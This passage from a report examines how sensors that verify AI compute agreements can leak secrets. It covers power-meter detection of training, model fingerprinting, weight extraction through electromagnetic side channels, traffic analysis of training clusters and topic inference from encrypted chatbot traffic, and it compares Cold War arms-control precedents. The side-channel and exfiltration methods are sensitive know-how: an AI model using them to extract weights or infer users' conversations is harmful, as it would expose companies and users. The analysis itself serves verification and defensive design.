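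Averaging readings over a window of τ seconds similarly shrinks a swing that repeats f times a second to |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)| of its original size. For a once-a-second cycle, a half-second window leaves about 64% of the swing, and a one-second window removes it completely.

With a fast enough meter, the simulated detector flagged at least 96% of five-minute recordings of ordinary training. It was set to give false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run, so a detector with no useful information would have flagged only about 1% of the training recordings. These results are good, but the data came from a simulated data center. The detector also looks for any regular cycle within the range it searches, and other equipment can produce one.

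The rhythm may not reach the building's meter. *EasyRider* is a design for rack power supplies that spreads the sudden 80% drop over tens of seconds, because such swings can destabilize the electricity grid. If data centers adopt such equipment to satisfy grid operators, a meter on the building side of it will show much less than one on the chip side.

A meter on one rack should give a clearer signal than a meter on the whole building. Meters on several racks might show which racks are working on the same job, because their power use would rise and fall together. A meter on one server would combine the power use of only a few chips, though the server's power supply may smooth out the fastest changes. There is less evidence about racks and servers than about single chips, and the two H200 experiments used a probe on one chip at a time.

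Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the chip's power cables and took 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 25 non-AI workloads and 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights. Their classifier sorted the 930 recordings into training, answering (inference) and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time, even on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the recordings were of training.

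Such fast sampling was mostly unnecessary. Nearly all the useful variation was below 20,000 cycles a second, and the classifier did almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. A host therefore couldn't rely on a limit of, say, 100,000 samples a second to make a meter this close to the chip safe.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reported a different test on an H200. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 samples a second, while it ran one small model (168 million weights) and some non-AI work. He trained his detector only on the permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers), and it flagged anything else.

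The detector flagged every five-second window of ordinary training in the development recordings. On a separate day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the model was generating text and 0.1% of those in which the chip was idle. Kimpson had chosen a threshold meant to flag 5% of permitted work, so a detector that couldn't distinguish training from permitted work would have flagged about 5% of the training.

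The current also differs between reading a prompt and writing the answer. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the detector's examples, the detector flagged all of it as unfamiliar. The chip handles a whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, but it generates an answer one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. Readings from a chip that serves customers could therefore show how busy it is and perhaps whether people are sending long documents or asking for long answers.

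An alarm doesn't identify the undeclared work. Non-AI programs scored in the same range as training, and the detector also flagged a run that went through all the steps of training but discarded every weight update. The signal shows what kind of calculation the chip is doing, but not whether a model is improving.

### Can the readings identify a particular model?

Power readings can reveal which AI model is running if the model is on a short list of candidates. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Energon* on transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They used an Nvidia A40, an older data center chip, and read its built-in power and temperature sensors seven times a second for two minutes. They collected 100 recordings for each of eight published language models and eight vision models.

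A classifier identified which of four families a language model came from with 89% accuracy on average across five tests, and 95% in the best one. The study gives no baseline, but four of the eight language models were from the T5 family, so always guessing T5 would have scored 50%. For the vision models, average accuracy was about 85%, compared with 37.5% for always guessing the largest family.

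The classifier did better once the model's family was known. It distinguished the four T5 models by their number of attention heads (parallel parts of each layer) with 100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It also distinguished two Meta models by their number of layers with 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A slow meter could reveal architecture here partly because the models differed a lot in size. The T5 models ranged from 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers to 24 of each, and the larger models used more power and warmed the chip faster. The classifier also only had to decide which of a few known models a recording resembled, rather than count the layers of an unfamiliar model from its power use.

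Chaudhuri and colleagues also used what they had learned to build stand-ins for two of the vision models. They altered images until the stand-ins misclassified them, and on average about 94% of these attacks also worked on the original models. A spy could use a leaked architecture this way without having the weights. But the study doesn't compare these stand-ins with ones of a different design, so it is unclear how much the leaked architecture helped.

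### The size of the secret

Some secrets about an AI model are small enough to leak through almost any measurement. Identifying one model from a list of eight takes only three bits of information, the answers to three yes-or-no questions. If a model may have up to 128 layers, specifying the exact number takes seven bits.

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each holds 560 billion bits. Sending them at 5,000 bits a second would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years, while seven bits would take just over a thousandth of a second. The example of the weights comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit.

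The same arithmetic limits how much any meter can reveal. A meter that reports one 16-bit number a second would take more than 1,100 years to produce 560 billion bits, and no method of analysis can extract more information than the readings contain. A host therefore has a strong reason to prefer a slow meter, and the agreement could set the limit by capping the sampling rate and resolution.

A fast probe has no such limit in practice. Kimpson's equipment recorded 16 bits about 200,000 times a second, so it collected 560 billion bits in about two days. The recording didn't necessarily contain any weights, because most of it was noise and repetition, and the current at any moment comes from an enormous number of calculations happening together. But the host is then relying on the analysis being difficult, which may change, rather than on a fixed limit on how much data can be recorded.

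Some valuable secrets are smaller than a full model. Many companies adapt an openly available model by training a small set of extra weights. If those secret weights number a thousandth of the 70 billion in the full model, they hold 560 million bits and would take only about 31 hours to send at 5,000 bits a second.

### How close has anyone come to reading weights?

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from a chip, but under much easier conditions than a data center would offer. They held an electromagnetic probe beside the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia device, and took 20 billion samples a second. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny two-layer image-processing network.

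The method tests one weight at a time. The attacker feeds the network chosen inputs and predicts how many bits inside the chip will flip for each possible value of the weight. He then compares these predictions with thousands of recordings, and the predictions for the correct value should match best. In most cases Horvath and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, although combining several signals reduced this to about 10,000 in one example.

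A model with 70 billion weights has about 243 million times as many weights as that first layer. Horvath and colleagues say that computing every weight of a full model remains a challenge. Their trick of choosing the inputs doesn't work on language models, which convert each word into fixed numbers before the first calculation.

They also tried a weaker version of the attack from a distance. An antenna one meter from an RTX 4090, a chip for gaming computers, picked up signals through a pane of glass while the chip ran a language model with a billion weights. The signals clearly showed the number of tokens in each answer, but traces of the weights were much fainter. Using two million recordings and assuming the attacker already knew seven neighboring weights, they ranked 5,106 possible values for the eighth. In three tests, the right value ranked first, fifth and twelfth.

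This leakage is real, and attacks usually improve. But these attacks used an electromagnetic probe over a chip or a distant antenna that picked up a radio signal at more than two billion cycles a second. A power meter on a building or rack averages away that kind of detail. The host should worry more about what else might be inside the meter's housing, since a hidden radio receiver in the same room could pick up signals that the meter can't.

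Users' data fall somewhere in between. The antenna experiment found statistical traces of the inputs but did not reconstruct any text. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes attacks that rebuilt images from the power use of reconfigurable chips running simpler networks. The paper also notes that AI workloads vary much more than the encryption programs on which researchers developed these techniques, which makes the recordings noisier. Separating one person's prompt from the others by power alone would be harder still on a busy data center chip that handles many users' requests together.

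### What network traffic shows without its contents

Network taps can collect far more than power meters. Without opening any messages, a tap can record how much data passes, when, and between which machines. At the edge of the building, the addresses and amount of data may reveal which companies or government agencies use the data center and how heavily. Inside the building, the same information reveals how the chips work together.

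Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, showed how much the internal traffic reveals. They wanted to help a cloud company find faults in customers' training jobs without seeing the customers' software. Their data came from network switches and included the time, source, destination and size of each flow, but not its contents.

Chips that exchange data during training almost always belong to the same job. Jiang and colleagues used one minute of traffic to group 2,880 chips this way and found 19 separate jobs, which the company's internal users confirmed. They then worked out how each job had divided its model. In one arrangement, different chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results along in small, equal-sized packages. In another, chips hold copies of the same layers and exchange large amounts of data at the end of each step to keep the copies the same.

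The method correctly identified the arrangement for every pair of communicating chips in five jobs that each used 1,024 chips. Always guessing the more common arrangement would have been right at least half the time. In another test on 1,024 chips, the reconstructed timeline of the training steps was within 0.3% of the job's own logs. A rival could use such a timeline to see how efficiently a laboratory trains and how often its runs stall.

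Jiang and colleagues could not observe traffic that stayed inside a server, but they had the advantage of knowing which chips were in each one. A verifier would probably have a similar map of the hardware, because it has to know where its taps are and whether they cover everything.

The volume of traffic could also indicate the size of the model, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this. Chips that hold copies of a model must share a correction for each weight after every training step. With 70 billion weights and two bytes per correction, each copy produces about 140 gigabytes of corrections per step. Someone who knew how the host divided and compressed the data could estimate the number of weights from the traffic.

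### When the tap can read the contents

If network traffic is unencrypted, a tap in the right place can copy sensitive data directly. The traffic MIRI describes includes exchanges between users and the chips, intermediate results passing between racks, the corrections that chips share during training, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. Someone who copies a full checkpoint has the model's weights without needing any further analysis.

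Jiang and colleagues measured typical traffic of 100 to 180 gigabits a second in a working cluster. At 100 gigabits a second, the 560 billion bits of the example model would pass through a tap in less than six seconds. Sending them out over a channel of 5,000 bits a second would take three and a half years. The host's safety therefore depends heavily on what the tap can store and send out, and controls on outgoing data matter much more for a tap than for a power meter.

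The placement of the tap also affects what it could reveal. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the devices sit at the edge of the data center and the verifier receives only hash commitments. Training traffic between chips would not normally cross that edge, but users' prompts and the model's answers would, as would a checkpoint if the host moved it to another site.

A model's intermediate results can be sensitive even if they look like meaningless numbers. Some models send each token to a few specialized parts, called experts. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies in which researchers reconstructed users' text from records of which experts received each token. If a data center puts the experts on different chips, the destinations of its internal traffic may reveal some of the same information. But real systems process many users' tokens in one batch, which would make it harder to tell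 whose token went to which expert.

### What encrypted chats still give away

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. The common methods add a small, fixed amount of data to each message, so longer messages produce longer packets. An eavesdropper can learn more from chatbot traffic because chatbots send each answer in small pieces as they generate it. Packet sizes therefore reflect the lengths of the words, and packet timing reflects how fast the model produces them.

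*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this was enough to recognize a topic. The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it with the help of a language model. They sent each version to 28 chatbot models up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the replies about money laundering, including replies to versions of the question that were not in its training data.

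For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The classifier scored lower on Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%) and Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%), perhaps because these services send more tokens in each packet.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic without any false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. This projection is less certain than the main result because each model was tested on fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions. Even if none of those questions caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be about one in 4,000. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms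 for every conversation on the topic, and the classifier would usually miss that conversation.

The technique is therefore more convincing for watching a few people than for searching all of a data center's traffic for a rare topic. *NetEcho* (2025) describes a more ambitious attack, which estimates each token's length from the packets and tries to recover whole conversations. Padding the messages or sending tokens in groups reduces the leak, but none of the three remedies McDonald and Bar Or tested eliminated it.

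A host can't make a tap harmless by encrypting users' traffic, because the tap can still record packet sizes and times. A tap at the edge of a data center can record these for everyone the data center serves, while an eavesdropper in a café can record them only for the people using that Wi-Fi.

### Would these results hold in a working data center?

Many of these results probably would not hold in full. *Energon* worked from a known list of every model that might be running. A rival is likely to be most interested in an unreleased model, for which it has no recordings, and a classifier trained on eight models will match it to the closest of the eight. Extra features of a new design might look unfamiliar, but the spy would have to work out what they were.

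Most of the chip experiments also ran one job at a time. When Chaudhuri and colleagues ran large matrix calculations alongside a language model, their classifier still identified the model's family about 89% of the time. But that test used one chip running a few programs. A building may contain thousands of chips serving many models to customers whose demand changes by the minute, and a meter on the whole building measures only the total power use.

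A classifier developed on one laboratory setup can mislabel recordings from another. Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings, made on the same type of chip. One version labeled all the prompt reading as training, while the other did so only 2.4% of the time. A user could not have known in advance from the classifiers themselves which one to trust.

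Readings also drift from day to day. When Kimpson used about four minutes of text generation as his only reference, the detector flagged 29% of text generation from other days as unfamiliar, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Using reference recordings from several days gave much better results.

Unlike an ordinary spy, a verifier can leave its meter in place for years, and the host has to tell it what the chips are supposed to be doing. Kimpson's method also requires the host to run each declared workload while the verifier records it, which gives the verifier labeled examples from the chips it wants to monitor. These examples are meant for checking compliance, but an intelligence service could also use them to recognize the host's models later, including at other sites that use the same type of chip.

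## Can a sensor be made unable to see more than was agreed?

A host can limit what a verifier learns by accepting only capability-limited sensors, whose hardware cannot collect more than the two sides agreed. A simple energy meter that reports a total once a minute has no record of what happened within the minute. Another meter might take a million readings a second, calculate the same total and delete the individual readings. Its reports would look identical, but the host would have to trust that the deletion worked and that no later update would switch it off.

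Hosts need to limit what a verification sensor can see because a good one is usually also good for spying. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The technology of verification* points out that arms control uses the same instruments as military intelligence. Negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s limited several of these instruments, but they never relied on hardware alone.

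### Aerial cameras under Open Skies

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allowed its members, from North America to Russia, to fly unarmed observation aircraft over any part of one another's territory. Ground resolution, the smallest distance at which a sensor shows two objects as separate, could be no finer than 30 centimeters for cameras, 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. The treaty also banned equipment for collecting other electronic signals, which would have ruled out antennas like those reported in UNSCOM's camera relay.

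A camera captures finer detail from a lower height. By SIPRI's formula, a camera with a 5-centimeter focal length and ordinary film could show details of about 30 centimeters from 1,500 meters up, and 15 centimeters from 750 meters. The members therefore worked together to determine a minimum flying height for each type of camera.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty* describes the procedure. Up to 40 foreign experts could spend three eight-hour periods examining the aircraft on the ground. They then tested its cameras in flight over groups of black and white bars of different widths. The resolution was the width of the narrowest bar they could make out on the original negative. The aircraft could not fly missions until they agreed on the results.

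The camera could not prevent a pilot from flying too low, so the host reviewed the flight plan and put its own monitors on board, or it could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. On the way to and from the observation flight, covers that could be removed only from outside the aircraft kept the sensors from recording.

The limits kept the verifier from seeing fine detail, but the Congressional Research Service (2019) says the sensors could collect basic information on military forces and activities. The loss was greatest in bad weather, when the verifier had to rely on radar, which works through clouds but had the coarsest resolution limit. At that limit of three meters, a ten-meter truck is only three or four spots long in the image.

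### Neutron counters for missiles

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the United States worried that a canister for the SS-25, a permitted missile with one warhead, might conceal a banned SS-20, which had three. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by counting the neutrons that came through the canister.

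A neutron count reveals much less about a warhead than a gamma-ray spectrum, which can show what materials are inside. Sandia designed the American detector, and Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same equipment under the START and New START treaties. A specification from START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission describes a helium-3 detector surrounded by polyethylene, with a counting time of about 150 seconds. The polyethylene slows the neutrons before the helium registers them, so the count contains almost no information about their original energies.

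The two sides set the rules in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. They used measurements of two missiles of each type as benchmarks. At later inspections, the Americans could choose up to 14 measuring points on a canister. The missile passed if every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister and let the inspectors look inside. The Soviets could also buy one of the first three detectors, study it for 30 days and refuse permission to use that type.

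The wide tolerance protected the host from false alarms but left the verifier with ambiguous readings. The agreed remedy was to open the canister, which could reveal more than a better detector would have. The inspectors also chose one canister to open at each site even if all the readings were normal, so they didn't depend entirely on the counter.

START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, used the counter for a simpler question, whether an object such as a cruise missile was non-nuclear. The US State Department's *Annex 15 Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* has the host's escort take the readings while the inspectors watch. The escort first measures the background radiation at least ten meters from the object. If the average background is B counts, the object passes as long as no measuring point averages more than

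B + 4√B

With a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. Random variation would push a harmless object over the limit only about once in 30,000 measurements, but a weak source that added 30 counts would usually pass. The host chose where to measure and could have raised the limit by picking a place with more background radiation. The annex therefore capped the background at 450 counts, which kept the limit less than 85 counts above background. Highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons, so the measurement might have missed a weapon without plutonium.

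### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union assembled SS-25s at a plant in Votkinsk, and American inspectors lived beside it to check that no SS-20s came out. A machine called CargoScan would X-ray each missile in its railcar so that the inspectors could measure the missile's second stage. A full X-ray might also have revealed how the rocket motor was built.

The December 1989 memorandum therefore limited the image to two strips, along the top and bottom of the second stage, and excluded the middle 139 centimeters of the missile's height. Each pixel represented 7.2 millimeters, which was fine enough to measure a stage 307 centimeters long but would have blurred small features.

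CargoScan could have photographed more than the agreement allowed. The Soviets marked the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off, and they could shield the parts the Americans were not allowed to see. They also put radiation detectors on the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them afterward. If the beam had strayed outside that area, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, then take another.

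CargoScan was ready in January 1990, according to American experts. In late February, Soviet officials objected to its magnetic tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The objection to the tape made sense because a tape could preserve an image that the inspectors were supposed to have erased. Lifflander (2015) describes the whole crisis as a disagreement over whether the machine was ready.

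On March 1 the Soviets presented a railcar containing a missile but refused to let the Americans X-ray it. The car sat in a building at the American post until March 9, when the Soviets took it away and two more cars left without being X-rayed. The inspectors had the first missile's canister opened and examined the other cars by hand, and the US secretary of state protested. Delegations from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns without reducing what the X-ray scanner could do under the agreement. The scanner was working by the end of the month.

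The two governments had agreed on the limits, down to the millimeter, only ten weeks before the confrontation, but they still had to agree that this particular machine stayed within those limits. Because of the dispute, the United States missed at least three X-rays, though it had other ways to check the missiles.

Simpler instruments caused less trouble. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans used an infrared scanner to measure the outside of vehicles leaving Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors at an American plant in Magna, Utah, used a long striped pole. Neither could show a vehicle's contents. At Votkinsk, anything with a cargo space shorter than 14 meters could leave unopened, so the scanner would presumably have missed any missile stages shipped separately.

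### Blinded chemical and radiation analysis

Chemical inspectors have a harder problem, because the instrument they need can identify far more than banned weapons. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records a pattern for each chemical, which could expose a company's secret ingredient. OPCW inspectors can run theirs in a "blinded" mode, where software checks the patterns against an agreed library and reports only the matches. A new nerve agent missing from the library may go unreported, and the inspectors can't examine the full data to resolve a doubtful match.

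Gamma-ray detectors would pose a similar problem in inspections for secret nuclear tests, because they can also reveal radioactive materials unrelated to a test. Software can limit the display to isotopes that would point to a nuclear explosion. Baker notes that the comprehensive test ban, which would authorize such inspections, is not on track to enter into force, so nobody has used this method to investigate a suspected violation under the treaty.

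In both cases the instrument collects the extra detail and the software hides it, so the host gets less protection than from a neutron counter, which never measures the energies.

### Averaging a data center's power

Averaging its readings is the easiest way to limit what a power meter reveals. A hypothetical data center draws 25 megawatts on average while training a model and 5 megawatts when its chips are waiting. During training, its power rises and falls by 10 megawatts with every four-second step, and a smaller ripple repeats every 0.4 seconds. The chips occasionally pause for 20 seconds to save the model.

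If the two repeating patterns are smooth waves, the averaging formula given earlier for power meters produces these results:

| Pattern | Actual change | One-second averages | One-minute averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple every 0.4 seconds | ±2 MW | ±0.25 MW at most | None |
| Training step every 4 seconds | ±10 MW | ±9 MW | None |
| 20-second pause | 20 MW drop | 20 MW drop | 6.7 MW drop if it falls within one reading |
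| Start or end of training | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |

One-second averages hide most of the ripple but leave the training steps almost fully visible. One-minute averages remove the steps because exactly 15 of them fit into each minute. The pause still shows, but a rival could no longer tell a 20-second drop of 20 megawatts from a 40-second drop of 10 megawatts. The start and end of the run are still obvious.

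Different models would need different averaging windows. If each training step took 40 seconds, about a fifth of the swing would remain in the one-minute averages.

The verifier can still estimate total computing from slow readings, but those readings lose the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues' simulated detector used to recognize training. A slow meter could therefore be enough for an agreement that caps total computing. An agreement that bans training but lets models answer questions might need a faster meter or other evidence.

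### Fixed cameras and simple network taps

A camera at a data center could watch only the loading bay. If its sensor is 1,000 pixels wide and its view is ten meters wide, each pixel covers one centimeter. A server rack 60 centimeters wide would span 60 pixels, enough to count racks entering and leaving, but a letter five millimeters high would span only half a pixel. The verifier could see that a rack had left but not read its label, and so might miss a swap between two similar machines.

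The host also has to fix the camera in place. The cameras at Votkinsk had fixed fields of view, but the equipment list included adjustable mounts, so someone could presumably have pointed them elsewhere. A low-resolution sensor is safer than a high-resolution one behind a blurry lens, because software can sometimes correct blur.

Network taps are harder to limit because everything on the link may enter the device. One solution is a tap whose circuits can only count bytes, with no memory for the contents and no way to load new instructions. A link running at 100 gigabits a second carries six trillion bits a minute, but a 40-bit counter can hold the byte total for that minute and is too small to store a model's weights.

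The 1989 memorandum offers a precedent for restricting equipment to fixed functions. Inspectors patrolling the fence at Votkinsk had to use radios with no components for operating on a second frequency, and the Soviets could examine the radios at any time. It is much harder to confirm that a modern chip has no additional functions.

A byte counter also gives the verifier very little information. It can't distinguish chips sharing the results of a training step from a customer copying backup files. The hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would provide much better evidence, but it has to process the contents to calculate the hashes. If a tap's functions are fixed, its owner can't correct a mistake or replace a broken hash method without changing the hardware.

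### How the missing detail can come back

A limit on each reading may fail if the verifier can combine readings. Suppose a meter reports the average power over the past 60 seconds and updates that average every second. Two consecutive reports share 59 seconds, so 60 times the difference between them equals the power in the newest second minus the power in the second that dropped out. Someone who knows how much power the data center used during one idle minute can work out the power for every second that follows.

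This calculation multiplies errors by 60, but an error of 0.01 megawatts would become only 0.6 megawatts, which is small compared with a 10-megawatt swing. Sixty one-minute meters would leak information in the same way if their minutes started one second apart. The host can prevent this by requiring all the meters to start each minute together and report only when it ends.

Simple readings can reveal a lot when combined, as the neutron counters showed. For the benchmark measurements, the two sides used at least 73 positions around each canister, and the Americans were allowed a computer with contour-mapping software. For ordinary inspections, the Americans were limited to far fewer measuring points and three programmable calculators. Under Open Skies, aircraft similarly could not normally circle a site or cross the same point twice on one flight. Overlapping photographs from different angles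 can produce a three-dimensional image.

Analysts can also recover a weak pattern from a long record. If the training steps in the example took 4.1 seconds instead of four, about 0.2 megawatts of the swing would remain in the one-minute averages. Suppose other equipment adds random variation of about one megawatt to each reading. After an hour, the error in estimating the pattern would be roughly as large as the pattern itself, but after a day the error would shrink to about a fifth of the pattern's size.

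This works only if the training is very regular. If the length of each step varies randomly by 1%, the rhythm drifts by a quarter of a cycle in about 40 minutes, and more data then helps much less. Several different step lengths would also produce the same pattern in the averages, so a rival would need other information to choose between them.

Restrictions in software are the easiest to reverse. If a meter samples quickly and averages the results in software, a new program is enough to make it report the fast readings. An electrical filter in front of the sampling circuit is harder to change, but it may weaken a signal without removing it. A basic filter with a ten-second time constant would leave about 6% of the four-second swing, or 0.6 megawatts. A fast 16-bit meter with a range of 40 megawatts can register changes about a thousand times smaller than that. Software could therefore amplify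 the remaining signal unless the agreement also capped the sampling rate and precision.

The host can also do some of the limiting itself, as the Soviets did with their shielding at Votkinsk. Power supplies like *EasyRider* could smooth swings in power draw before they reached the meter. The verifier would then worry that the host was hiding too much. At Votkinsk, the Americans could insist that certain points on the missile's second stage appear in every image. At a data center, the verifier could check the total energy used over several days, since a battery can change when a building draws power but can't run the chips for long without recharging.

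## Can equipment process data on site and send out only a verdict?

A slow power meter can't show whether a data center ran a banned model, because the evidence is in the data that the host most wants to hide. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with warheads. A detector good enough to recognize a warhead can also reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium or enriched uranium inside.

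Since the late 1980s, engineers have been developing information barriers, systems that measure something secret and display only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Several prototypes have worked in laboratories. But Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after thirty years of research none had satisfied both the host and the inspector. According to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

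### Checking a property or matching a template

Some information barriers check attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might get that item by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile.

An attribute check needs no secret reference measurement, but a plain lump of plutonium with the right mass and composition would pass. Comparing warheads with a template exposes more fakes and can take minutes with a simple detector, but the two sides have to store the template securely. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every later comparison depends on the template being authentic. If the warhead used to make the template is a fake,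 identical fakes will pass too.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA chose to check attributes in the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium from weapons programs while its form was still secret. Shea, who headed the agency's office for the initiative, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could measure freely but could not extract secrets, and found none.

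The experts settled on three questions: whether plutonium is present, whether it contains less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (as weapons material does), and whether its total mass is above an agreed threshold (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*). The experts deliberately did not try to establish that an object was a warhead.

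Their specification allowed no hard drives. Secret data would stay in memory that loses its contents without power, and a separate circuit would cut the power if anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement. Inspectors could see all the data in an "open" mode, used with unclassified test material. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was on, which made it harder to rig the equipment to work correctly only during tests. A hidden program might still have recognized the test material from its radiation, because the unclassified samples could be quite different from the real items.

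American engineers demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. They lost a lot of time to intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the system displayed no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, but then the verifier would need assurance that the host wasn't using the display to tamper with the system.

By November 2001 the governments were close to a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in it, and the work ended the next year. The final report found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. That finding looks optimistic because VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* records Shea saying that instrument authentication was unresolved.

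Britain and Norway began work on an information barrier in 2007, according to *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012). This was the first such project to pair a nuclear power with a state that had no nuclear weapons. A leak would have exposed British secrets and risked breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons. The first prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and the second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The team published its software and circuit diagrams, but the diagrams couldn't prove what was inside the device's commercial microcontroller.

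### Simpler machines

To make the chip itself easier to trust, Kütt and Glaser built a template system at Princeton around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. It is implausible that anyone hid a flaw in it at the time to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist.

The computer sorted 262,144 gamma-ray detections into 12 energy ranges. It then calculated

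χ² = Σ (M − T)²/T

where M is the measured count in each range and T is the count in the template. A larger total means a worse match. The test clearly separated 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source from 150 in which Kütt and Glaser had added a weak cesium-137 source. At the count rate they expect in an inspection, each measurement would take two or three minutes.

A chip's age helps only if the chip is genuinely old. A company still makes the 6502, and a state could manufacture a rigged copy. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine chips with X-ray microscopes, which is much more practical for the 6502's 4,237 large transistors than for the billions of tiny ones in a modern chip.

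Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no processor or software, using about 500 ordinary parts such as resistors and transistors. It measures how long neutrons take to pass through an object and reach a detector. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, which would otherwise arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse that produced them. The circuit discards signals outside an agreed time window and uses a row of lights to show how many neutrons arrived within it.

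The inspector divides the count rate in this window by the rate in a second window, where uranium has no such absorption. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard errors. Only 15 parts of the circuit handled the raw signal, few enough for a host to examine closely. But the detector, its power supply and the neutron generator could also be rigged. The team has not tested plutonium or an object shaped like a real weapon component.

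### Warhead comparison without measuring the secret

The lights on Kowitt and colleagues' device show counts, which could reveal something about the object. The team therefore placed uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so the inspector measured the foil and the object together. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, found that an inspector could still work out an upper limit on the object's mass. They calculated that a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make this limit too high to be useful.

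Another method adds the secret to its opposite, so the total is the same whatever the secret is. It is a physical form of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested it with detectors in which neutrons create visible bubbles (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

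Suppose a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it, but only 500 with a warhead in the way. The host secretly puts 700 bubbles in the detector beforehand. When the inspector exposes it behind an identical warhead, the total is about 1,200. Every other detector also ends up at about 1,200, so the inspector sees the same count everywhere, apart from random noise.

The host could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which sets go with the others. If there are n objects and all but the reference are fakes, the host's chance of escaping detection is at most

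1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

where β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch. With ten objects and β at 10%, the host escapes at most 19% of the time, and repeating the test lowers that further.

Philippe and colleagues used aluminum and steel cubes in place of warheads. An object identical to the reference gave the expected flat result. Three altered arrangements were easy to detect, but replacing one steel cube with an aluminum one gave a weaker signal that would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

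The secrecy depends on the host following the procedure. If the prepared detectors don't match the object, the bubble counts show where they differ, which may reveal part of the design. That risk discourages cheating, but an honest host could also leak a secret by mixing up two sets of detectors.

### An audit room inside the data center

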